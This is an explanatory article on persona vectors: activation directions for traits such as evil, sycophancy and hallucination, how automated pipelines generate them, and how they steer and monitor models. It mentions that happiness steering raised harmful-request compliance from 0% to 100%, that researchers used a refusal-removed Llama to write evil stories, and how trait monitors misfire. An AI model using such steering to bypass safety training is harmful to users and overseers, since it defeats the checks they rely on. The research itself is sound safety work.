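# Automated generation of persona vectors from natural-language trait descriptions

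## What is a persona vector, and how were such vectors made before the work was automated?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. To find it, researchers record the model's activations while it shows the trait and while it does not, average each set, and take the difference. They can use the vector to push a model towards or away from the trait, to detect when further training is shifting a model's character, or to filter out training text that would shift it. Since July 2025, researchers have been able to produce such vectors from a short written description of the trait, using language models for most of the preparation. Before that, people wrote or gathered the contrasting material themselves, though they already used models for parts of the work.

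"Persona" has no settled meaning in this research, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that authors use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Their working definition is a behavioural disposition specified by a description in ordinary language and a rubric (written instructions for scoring answers). One of their examples is "evil", a malicious wish to harm or manipulate people. Suppose a user finds a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash and asks a model what to do. An evil answer recommends keeping the money and returning the wallet empty because the neighbour should have been more careful, while a harmless answer recommends returning everything. The persona vector for evil represents the average difference in the model's activations between evil and harmless answers.

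### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "truthfulness", which splits into "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from these numbers and adds the result back to them. Activations are the numbers produced while the model processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

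The residual stream is the running list itself, one for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. If $h_\ell$ stands for a token's list as it reaches layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ for whatever that layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell.$$

In GPT-2-XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list holds 1,600 numbers. Each layer includes a step called attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list at the final token of the wallet question contains some information from the whole question. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording activations at the last token.

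### A trait as a direction

A list of 1,600 numbers fixes a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and the difference between two points is an arrow with a length and a direction. Two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Imagine a residual stream of only two numbers, which average (5, 2) over answers that advise stealing the wallet's cash and (1, 2) over answers that advise returning it. The difference is (4, 0), an arrow along the first axis, and that arrow would be the evil vector. The second number has the same average in both batches, so it drops out. Real vectors come from the same subtraction at a chosen layer:

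$$v_\ell = \bar{h}^{+}_\ell - \bar{h}^{-}_\ell,$$

where the bars stand for averages, the plus sign for answers that show the trait and the minus sign for answers that do not.

Averaging matters because any two answers about a wallet differ in much besides malice. One may be longer, or mention the police. Over many questions, these incidental differences mostly cancel out, but anything that always accompanies the trait remains. If all the evil answers in a set are also curt, the vector points partly towards curtness, and the calculation won't reveal this. The choice of contrasting material therefore largely determines what the vector means, so it matters who makes that choice.

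Researchers can use a vector in two ways, which Zou and colleagues call reading and control. To read, they multiply a new activation by the vector, number by number, and add up the products; a high total suggests that the trait is present. To control, they use the vector to change the activation. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), defines the field by these two uses. Both rest on the assumption that a trait lies along a single direction, which researchers have reason to doubt in some cases.

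### Steering, system prompts and judges

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,v_\ell.$$

The number $c$ is the steering coefficient. Adding the evil vector with a positive $c$ should shift a model that would normally tell the user to return the wallet towards telling them to keep the cash, and a negative $c$ should shift it the other way. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the addition ends. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that larger coefficients degraded the text, so they restricted the range. A given coefficient also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, rescale the vector so that $c$ is a fraction of the stream's typical size at that layer.

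A simpler way to change a chat model's behaviour is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation that tells the model how to respond. A pair of contrasting system prompts might tell the model to be malicious or kind before it answers the same wallet question. Panickssery and colleagues wrote such pairs by hand, but used them as an alternative to steering. Their pair for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, describes an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good and one that thinks for itself and is always truthful. They tested whether a vector could achieve anything that an instruction could not, and for most behaviours it could. On Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of choosing a hallucinated answer was 0.54 with no intervention, 0.52 with a system prompt asking for hallucination, 0.78 with the vector, and 0.87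 with both.

Researchers must also decide how evil each answer is. Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so researchers use a judge model, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and a rubric. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version, the judge returns a trait-expression score from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or the word "refusal" if the first model declined to respond. Advice to pocket the cash should score high, and advice to return it should score close to zero. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers on a ten-point scale. They found good agreement between a sample of its ratings and their own, but warned that the scores can shift with the wording of the rubric.

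### Contrast sets in 2023

The methods behind persona vectors took shape in 2023 and differ most in where the contrast comes from. The smallest contrast is a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the activations near the start of a new text. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

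The authors wrote these pairs themselves. They found most of their examples within minutes, but they tried many pairs to get ones that worked. They published eleven of the twelve vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability. To make an evil vector this way, a researcher would write two short phrases and try others if those didn't work. The method's weakness is that a single pair leaves little to average over. Panickssery and colleagues judged it inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the prompt, and used hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise.

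Zou and colleagues had meanwhile varied the instruction while keeping the text after it the same. To find a direction for honesty, they told a model, "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", then changed "an honest" to "a dishonest". The statements that followed were true sentences from an existing dataset. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences in activations varied most. The resulting vector separated held-out honest and dishonest cases with over 90% accuracy. Adding it made the model answer truthfully where it had been lying, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

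They also compared several ways of computing a direction for utility, which is roughly how pleasant a situation is. A trained classifier gave the direction that best distinguished high utility from low, but steering with that direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between two averages did best across their tests overall, which supports computing persona vectors by subtraction. In another experiment, adding a vector for happiness to Llama 2 Chat raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, so a vector can have effects that its name doesn't suggest.

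Language models were already writing some of this material before the work was automated. People wrote the templates, and most of the texts came from existing collections, often without labels. But Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to gather more than 1,200 short scenarios for six emotions, and GPT-3.5 to write pairs of situations that differed in risk or probability. They saw an advantage in unlabelled or self-generated text because it carries no bias from human annotators. Such text does avoid that bias, but the experimenters still supplied the word "honest" in the honesty experiment.

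Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, went further in tidying the comparison. (Later papers usually cite it as Rimsky et al., 2024, after the first author's other surname.) It uses multiple-choice questions with two options. For evil, a question about the wallet might offer (A) keep the cash and (B) return everything. The researchers append "A" to one copy and "B" to the other, record the activations at that letter, subtract, and average over the whole set. The two copies differ by a single token, so little else can creep in. For a set $D$ of questions $p$, each with an answer $c^+$ that shows the behaviour and an answer $c^-$ that does not, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

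$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\bigl[a_\ell(p,c^+) - a_\ell(p,c^-)\bigr],$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activation at the answer letter.

Each of the seven behaviours had a set of 290 to 1,000 questions. Four of the sets, including the one for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), came from a human-written collection that Anthropic had released. The sycophancy questions came from other existing datasets, and GPT-4 generated new questions for hallucination and refusal. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with no system prompt, adding the vector raised the average probability of the matching answer for six of the seven behaviours. The probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility but fell from 0.63 to 0.60 for sycophancy.

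A prepared set also fixes which end of the scale, or pole, counts as the trait, and relying on the trait's name alone can lead someone to steer the model the wrong way. For "survival instinct", Panickssery and colleagues' positive system prompt describes a model that is happy to be turned off, and their rubric gives the top score to answers that accept shutdown. In their sample answers, adding the survival-instinct vector makes the model accept being unplugged.

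### Models as authors of test questions

Language models had been writing test questions since at least 2022 for red teaming, the practice of finding inputs that make a chatbot behave badly. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write the questions so that they didn't have to pay people to do it. The chatbot answered, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Given only the opening of a numbered list of "questions to ask someone", the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher produced half a million distinct questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. Designing a prompt for a new behaviour typically took a few minutes.

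Questions written by a model can also be repetitive. When the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke as many offensive replies as possible, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible. The use of models to write test questions still spread. Later in 2022, Ethan Perez and a larger group published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Although the title mentions only model-written evaluations, the same project also produced the human-written questions that Panickssery and colleagues borrowed.

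By the end of 2023, models could write questions and grade answers, and researchers could turn prepared contrasting examples into a vector. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues combined these abilities in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), which introduced the automated pipeline. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, credit that work with building vectors from natural-language descriptions of traits. The pipeline takes a description of a trait and produces a vector. A generator model writes the contrasting system prompts, the questions and the rubric, and the target model, the one under study, answers the questions. In 2023, contrasting system prompts had been used as an alternative to steering, but the pipeline uses them to make the steering vectors.

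To make a vector for evil, the researcher no longer has to think up the wallet question or write either answer to it. But a person still has to choose the word "evil" and describe what it should mean. How much of the finished vector depends on those choices, and how much on the models that generated the rest?

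## How does a short description become a vector?

Making a persona vector takes three language models (a generator, a target and a judge) and one short trait description written by a human. Two later papers that adapted the July 2025 method give matching summaries of it: *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026).

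### Writing the test material

A trait description can be very short. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) described altruism in a single sentence, as answers that put helping others first even when the speaker loses or risks something and gets nothing back. Zeng and colleagues describe both ends of each trait. At the high end of "evil", a model pursues harmful, deceptive or malicious outcomes when it gets the chance, and at the low end it declines harmful framings and puts the user's safety first. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define evil more narrowly, requiring malice. Both definitions cover stealing from a neighbour's wallet, but a lie told for convenience might count as evil only under Zeng's.

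Feng and colleagues treated the two ends of a personality scale as separate traits. They wrote a description for each of the ten poles of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality. "Dependable" covers planning, reliability and attention to detail, while "careless" covers spontaneity, flexibility and little concern for details. Each pole got its own vector, so the vector for "careless" is not just the "dependable" vector with its sign reversed.

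The generator model uses the description to write five pairs of contrasting system prompts, forty questions and a rubric. Feng and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the generator, while Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Neural Transparency*. The choice of generator has some effect on the result. In one of Haiku's pairs for empathy, the positive prompt calls for deep understanding and active listening, while the negative prompt calls for detachment and instructs the model to dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant.

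The questions must allow answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. A malicious answer and a decent one to the wallet question are equally easy to imagine, whereas a request to multiply two numbers would give the model little chance to show the trait. Zeng and colleagues asked for forty diverse questions that could trigger the trait. They told the generator to vary the length, to replace words like "this" and "it" with what they refer to, and to check that each question would make sense on its own. One question for "hallucinating" asks for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy, which invites the target model to make them up.

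The original recipe uses twenty of the forty questions to build the vector and holds back the other twenty for testing it.

### Collecting and filtering the answers

The target model now answers the twenty extraction questions under every system prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt and question can produce different answers. The recipe therefore takes ten samples of each combination, which gives

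$$5 \text{ prompts} \times 20 \text{ questions} \times 10 \text{ samples} = 1{,}000 \text{ answers per pole},$$

or 2,000 in all. The wallet question alone gets 50 answers from the model in its evil role and 50 from the model in its harmless one.

Some of these answers won't match the prompt that produced them. A model with safety training may refuse to play the villain, or may play it so half-heartedly that the advice is decent after all. The judge model, which in most of these papers is OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer from 0 to 100, and the recipe drops those whose score doesn't fit the pole. Sun and Zhang state the rule most clearly. They keep a pair of answers only if the one written under the positive prompt scores at least 50 and its partner under the negative prompt scores below 50. (How far anyone can trust these scores is a separate matter.)

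A cutoff of 50 is lenient. A pair scored 50 and 49 passes and counts as much as a pair scored 100 and 0. The cutoff also applies only to the trait score, so text that is evil but nonsensical can pass. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give an example in which a steered model's response began with advice on influencing people and drifted into a story about a shooting in bed. It scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. They therefore have the judge score coherence separately and require more than 50 on both scales. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, apply nearly the same test, with a minimum of 50.

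Kocielnik and colleagues left the filter out, and their published samples include disclaimers that got through. When they asked OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, how it likes to spend a free afternoon, it began by saying that as an AI it has no personal experiences, both as a risk-seeker and as a cautious character. Disclaimers in both sets of responses bring the two averages closer together, which makes the difference between them shorter and noisier.

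### Averaging and subtracting

For each answer that survives, the researchers need the target model's activations. Sun and Zhang feed the finished answer back through the model and record the residual stream at every layer for every token. They then average over the answer's tokens. If answer $x$ has $T$ tokens and $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, the average is

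$$\bar{h}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}(x).$$

With $D^+$ for the answers that show the trait and $D^-$ for those that don't, the persona vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} \bar{h}_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} \bar{h}_\ell(x).$$

Because the averaging happens within each answer first, a long answer has no more influence than a short one.

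Wu and Henriksson computed vectors from the average over the answer's tokens, the average over the prompt's tokens, and the prompt's last token alone, but used only the answer average in their experiments. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, the original authors had compared answer tokens with prompt tokens before choosing the answer tokens. Even when the prompt's tokens are left out, attention may carry some trace of the instruction to be evil into the activations during an evil answer. Subtraction would not remove this trace, because the harmless answers follow a different instruction.

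### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose again that the residual stream holds only two numbers at the chosen layer. The first rises with malice and the second with curtness. (In a real model, the individual numbers have no such labels.) The target model gives an evil answer to the wallet question that is three tokens long, with activations (5, 3), (7, 5) and (6, 4). Their average is (6, 4). A second question asks what to do with a friend's secret. With one answer per pole to each question, the averages might be:

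| Question | Evil answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's wallet | (6, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Friend's secret | (4, 8) | (0, 5) |
| Average | (5, 6) | (1, 3) |

The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = (5, 6) - (1, 3) = (4, 3).$$

Its length, written $\lVert v \rVert$, is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$.

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream. If the model is in state $h = (1, 4)$ as it answers some new question, a steering coefficient $\alpha$ of 0.5 moves it to

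$$h + \alpha v = (1, 4) + 0.5 \times (4, 3) = (3, 5.5).$$

To monitor, the researcher changes nothing and instead measures how far a state lies along the vector's direction. This is the projection,

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where the dot stands for the same sum of products that researchers use to read a trait. Before steering, the new state's projection is $(1 \times 4 + 4 \times 3)/5 = 3.2$. After steering it is $(3 \times 4 + 5.5 \times 3)/5 = 5.7$. The increase of 2.5 is just the coefficient times the vector's length. For comparison, the average harmless answer has a projection of 2.6 and the average evil answer 7.6. The steered state has moved from close to the harmless average to slightly past the midpoint, which is 5.1.

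In the example, answers about the secret are curter than answers about the wallet, by 4 on the second number. Subtraction cancels this difference because both questions appear on both sides. It also cancels anything else about a question that affects both poles equally, including its topic and vocabulary.

The evil answers are curter than the harmless ones by 3 each time, so that difference stays in the vector alongside the 4 for malice. Steering with the vector therefore makes the model both nastier and more abrupt, and monitoring with it can raise false alarms. For example, an answer at (1, 8) is very blunt but no more malicious than the harmless average, yet its projection is 5.6, almost the same as that of the steered state.

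Filtering can bring back a difference that subtraction should have removed. Suppose the judge rejects the harmless answer about the secret. If the researchers drop only that answer, the harmless average becomes (2, 1) and the vector becomes (5, 6) − (2, 1) = (3, 5). It now points more towards curtness than malice, because only the malicious average still includes an answer about the secret. If they drop the whole pair, as Sun and Zhang do, the vector is (6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3), as before. Karny and colleagues judge each answer separately, which risks this kind of error. The risk should be small when most answers pass and larger for traits the target model often refuses to show.

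Kocielnik and colleagues ran into unwanted content when they tried to make a vector for risk-taking using a fixed set of twelve questions that people had written for the Big Five. Three of the questions concern planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. A risk-seeking character can hardly answer them without talking about spontaneity, or a cautious one without talking about organisation. The two sets of answers therefore differed in conscientiousness as well as risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that the original method, which generates new questions for each trait, would not have had this particular problem.

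The text didn't predict the vector's effect, though. The risk-seeking answers read as unconscientious, but adding the vector raised the model's ratings of itself on conscientiousness and every other Big Five dimension. Reading the answers can reveal an unintended trait, but not reliably what effect it will have.

### Choosing a layer

The subtraction produces one vector for each layer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which several of these papers use, has 28 layers and so yields 28 candidates. The formula doesn't determine which one to use, so researchers steer with several and keep the one that works best.

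Feng and colleagues tried five layers of this model. They steered with each of their ten vectors at a coefficient of 1, had the model answer held-out questions, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers. Without steering, the scores averaged 49.4 across the ten traits.

| Trait-expression score | Unsteered | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten traits | 49.4 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 71.4 | 56.7 |
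| Careless | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 84.4 | 17.5 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 48.3 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 84.4 | 63.9 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.2 |

Steering at layer 5 had almost no effect. Layer 20 was best for eight of the ten traits, and the two exceptions, dependable and calm, already scored above 93 without steering. The trait "careless" accounts for more than a third of the average gain at layer 20. Without it, layer 20 still has the highest average, at 69.9, compared with 61.5 at layer 15 and 61.1 at layer 25. However, a researcher who had tried only layers 15 and 25 would have concluded that the model could not be steered toward carelessness.

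*Steering at the Source* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, persona directions in the residual stream change gradually through the early layers, then turn sharply after the attention step of layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, the turn comes at layer 14. Steering the output of individual steps inside the layers had substantial effects only at these two places, except that hallucination in Qwen responded best at layer 19. Feng and colleagues steered the residual stream itself instead and arrived at the same layer of the same model.

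The best layer differs between models. Zeng and colleagues tested five layers and six coefficients, including zero, for each trait. The best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B, followed by 25, and most often 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. This search is the slowest part of the work. Testing all thirty combinations took about 10 hours per trait on a single graphics processor for the Qwen model, and nearly 13 for gpt-oss-20b without a tight limit on the length of its answers.

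Wu and Henriksson skipped the search and used a coefficient of 2 and one fixed layer near the middle of each model for all seven of their traits: layer 20 in Qwen3-4B, layer 32 in Qwen3-32B and layer 12 in gpt-oss-20b. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it makes weak effects hard to interpret. In their tests, steering towards a trait changed the quality of the small Qwen model's answers by an average of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the large one's by only 0.021. The larger model may be harder to disturb, or layer 32 may be a poor place to steer it.

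Karny and colleagues wanted only to monitor traits, so they chose their layer without steering. They had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait, five for each of five intensities. At every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, they fitted a straight line relating the requested intensity to the projection on the vector, and they chose the layer with the best fit, layer 20. A layer that is good for reading a trait may not be the best for changing it, so a vector chosen this way would need a separate test before being used for steering.

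### Testing the vector and setting its strength

The last step is to steer the model on the twenty questions that were not used to make the vector. A vector that captured only something about wallets and secrets should have little effect on questions about other subjects. In Feng and colleagues' test, the score for "inventive" was 63.3 without steering. It rose to 88.4 at a coefficient of 1 and 96.1 at 2, and fell to 42.3 at −1. The score for "dependable" was already at its ceiling, and the score for "self-interested" reached only 20.8 even at 2. Feng and colleagues appear to have used the same held-out questions to choose the layer, which slightly inflates the chosen layer's score, but not by enough to explain its lead of more than 14 points over the next best layer.

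Steering too strongly can make a model's output worse. Sun and Zhang varied the steering coefficient from −5 to 5 while Qwen2.5-7B played games about sharing money. At the extremes, its answers became repetitive and grandiose, its stated reasoning stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. They based most of their analysis on values between −3 and 3.

Those numbers mean little in another model, because the length of $v$ varies between models, layers and traits. In the worked example, a coefficient of 1 moves the state by 5, but with a vector of length 50 it would move it by 50. Wu and Henriksson's common coefficient of 2 therefore need not be an equal push in their three models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues correct for this by dividing the vector by its length and multiplying it by $\mu_\ell$, the average length of the residual stream at that layer:

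$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}.$$

They used a coefficient $c$ of 0.5 at layer 16 for evil in OLMo-3, and 0.3 at layer 20 for humour.

When monitoring a trait, researchers choose when to measure the activations. Sun and Zhang average them over the model's answer, then project the average onto the altruism vector. As expected, prompts that encouraged altruism gave higher projections than prompts that encouraged self-interest. But the self-interested prompts gave projections similar to those with no prompt at all. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may lie along a direction other than the reverse of altruism.

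Karny and colleagues take the reading earlier, at the last token of the system prompt, because they want to warn chatbot designers before the chatbot says anything. The requested intensity explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. But shorter prompts gave stronger readings than longer ones with the same meaning, and the readings became unreliable when a prompt lacked complete, punctuated sentences.

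### Variations on the recipe

Few later papers follow the original quantities exactly. Karny and colleagues gave their target model all forty questions under all ten system prompts but took only one answer each time, for 400 answers, a fifth of the original number. This left no questions for testing, so they used the 25 graded system prompts instead. Sun and Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write fifty moral dilemmas and combined each with five positive and five negative prompts, for 500 combinations.

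Kocielnik and colleagues simplified the recipe the most. They inserted an adjective and a short description for each pole into five fixed templates, such as one that tells the model to adopt the persona of someone deeply "risk-seeking and bold". They paired each template with the same twelve questions and took the model's single most probable answer, up to 160 tokens long, which gave 60 answers per pole. No generator model wrote any of the prompts or questions. They accepted these simplifications because they were comparing nine ways of making a vector and wanted conditions to be as similar as possible.

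In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wanted vectors for 275 roles, from "editor" to "ghost". They asked every role the same 240 questions under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 per model. Their judge sorts answers into three categories instead of scoring them out of 100: fully in the role, partly in it (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of the character), or not in it. The researchers average the full and partial performances separately, if there are at least ten of that kind, so a single role can yield two vectors.

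A role such as editor has no obvious opposite, so the method has to change. Lu and colleagues compare each role's average with the average over all the roles. *BILLY* (2025), which concerns professional roles such as environmentalist, instead contrasts a model's answers under role prompts with its answers under a neutral prompt similar to "You are a helpful assistant." Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five role prompts for each role.

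Contrasting evil and harmless prompts produces a vector that runs from one end of a scale to the other, while contrasting a role with a neutral prompt produces one that runs from the model's usual behaviour to the role. The second vector leaves out anything the role shares with that usual behaviour, so a neutral contrast would capture very little of a trait the model already shows by default, such as dependability in Qwen2.5-7B.

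Moskvoretskii and colleagues study base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so a system prompt telling such a model to be evil may have no effect. They therefore wrote about a character instead. The positive prompt begins, "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", and the negative one describes an Alex with a strong ethical compass. The wallet question becomes the start of a sentence for the model to finish, "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the rewriting. Base models don't reliably stop when an answer is complete, so the researchers cut each continuation off at 64 tokens. In the finished OLMo-3 base model, 72% of the pairs for evil passed the filter.

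The rest of the procedure stays the same. The vectors do not depend on the storytelling format. They still raised the scores for the trait when the researchers added them to the later, instruction-trained version of OLMo-3, which answers as an assistant rather than continuing a story about Alex.

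## Does it matter which model writes the prompts, and how?

A trait description is only a sentence or two long, so the generator model writes most of the text that shapes a persona vector. A different generator would write different prompts from the same description, and so would the same generator if researchers asked it for stories instead of instructions. After either change, the vector usually still steers the target model, but its direction and the version of the trait it brings out can change a lot.

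### Smaller generators

Feng and colleagues tested whether the choice of generator matters by replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had written the contrasting system prompts for their main results, with three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They steered Meta's LLaMA-3-8B with the resulting vectors and evaluated it on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. A trait's score is the sum of the scores for its two poles, and the best methods come close to 10. For comparison, they tried two ordinary prompts without any vector.

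| Method | PersonalityBench mean |
|---|---|
| Vector, prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Vector, prompts by Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Vector, prompts by Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Vector, prompts by Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |
| No vector, prompt with a model-written trait description | 9.43 |
| No vector, prompt with a single adjective | 8.39 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a large proprietary generator. That is fair if the vector only has to work at all, since even the smallest generator beat the single adjective. But its lead was 0.54 points, compared with 1.21 for Claude, and all three Qwen versions did worse than the prompt with a longer description. Someone who has only a small generator, and only wants to change the model's behaviour, might do better to use that prompt instead of a vector.

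Even Claude's lead over the adjective comes from two traits. Its vectors scored 9.81 for openness and 9.79 for neuroticism, compared with 6.31 and 7.18 for the adjective. On the other three traits, the two methods were within 0.05 points of each other. Feng and colleagues give only an overall mean for each generator, so the smaller models' lower scores may be spread evenly across the traits or confined to one or two. The gap of 0.12 between the two smallest models could easily be due to chance.

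### Same score, different direction

PersonalityBench scores the text that the steered model writes. A score of 9.28 shows that Qwen's prompts elicited each trait strongly enough to extract a vector for it by subtraction, but not that the vector was the same as the one from Claude's prompts.

To compare two vectors directly, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

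The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine close to 0.

In the earlier example of a two-number residual stream, the first number rises with malice and the second with curtness. One generator wrote curt villains, which gave the evil vector (4, 3). If another generator wrote smooth, talkative villains, the vector could be (4, −3). Both vectors add 4 to malice, so a judge that scores only malice might rate them equally, even though their cosine similarity is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. They would also give different results as monitors. The blunt but harmless answer at (1, 8) has a projection of 5.6 on the first vector, which is a false alarm, and −4 on the second.

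*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors made from the same multiple-choice datasets with different kinds of prompt. Some prompts already contained the answer, and some added instructions or five worked examples. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 and were highest when the prompts were nearly alike. Yet a dataset that gave an effective vector with one kind of prompt tended to give an effective one with the others. Effective steering is therefore little evidence that a different prompt would have given the same direction.

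### Descriptions, dialogue and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared prompt formats for an evil persona vector, trying two others besides their usual descriptions of the character Alex. In the dialogue version, Alex takes part in a short everyday conversation that breaks off just before his next line. In the narration version, the model reads a few example stories and then continues a new one from a neutral opening.

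The choice of generator mattered here because leading models routinely refused to write the evil stories. The researchers drafted them with a modified Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses requests, then filtered and rewrote the drafts by hand. They generated the dialogues with GPT-5.1 and edited those too. This took so much work that they tested only one trait.

The table gives the increase in the evil score, out of 100, from steering the OLMo-3 base model. Without steering, the scores were between 1 and 2.

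| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

(The reported averages are slightly lower than the plain mean of each row.)

All three vectors steer, and only the dialogue vector's effect on narration was too small to rule out chance. The test format made more difference than the source. Every vector had its largest effect on dialogue, and the narration vector affected dialogue more than the dialogue vector did. The ranking of the sources depends on the judge, since dialogue moved from last to first when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini. The description vector had a small lead, but its steered text was less coherent, averaging 56 out of 100 compared with about 71 for the other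 two.

The three vectors have similar effects but point in quite different directions, with a cosine below 0.5 for every pair. Changing only the judge moved the direction much less, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. Some of the distance between formats may be noise, because only 28% of the narration pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 72% for descriptions. The cosines between formats were also below 0.5 in a second base model, Apertus-8B, where the most effective vector for each test format was the one drawn from that format.

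### Which kind of evil?

If the vectors differ by more than noise, the steered answers should be qualitatively different. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with four motives that the psychologist Roy Baumeister called the roots of evil. The lost wallet can illustrate each motive.

| Root | Reason for the harm | What the finder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental evil | It is a means to something else | Keep the cash to pay the rent |
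| Threatened egotism | It answers a challenge or insult | Keep the cash because the neighbour once called him a failure |
| Idealism | A moral belief seems to justify it | Give the cash to a cause he thinks deserves it more |
| Sadism | It is enjoyable | Hide the wallet and watch the neighbour search |

GPT-4.1 assigned a root to each steered answer that scored above 50 for evil. Instrumental evil was the most common root with every vector. In OLMo-3, the description vector produced more threatened egotism than the others, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector brought out sadism and threatened egotism. So the format affects which kind of evil appears, but results from one model don't predict the effect in another.

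The researchers also labelled the answers used to make the vectors and found that few showed threatened egotism or idealism. They attribute this partly to their extraction prompts, and their published example shows how that could happen. It describes Alex as coldly calculating and as taking satisfaction in other people's pain, which suggests instrumental evil and sadism. It doesn't mention anyone insulting him or any cause he serves. The wallet question then gives him a chance to gain money but doesn't involve a quarrel. If nothing in the prompt or the question would provoke a motive, few answers will show it, and it will hardly affect their average.

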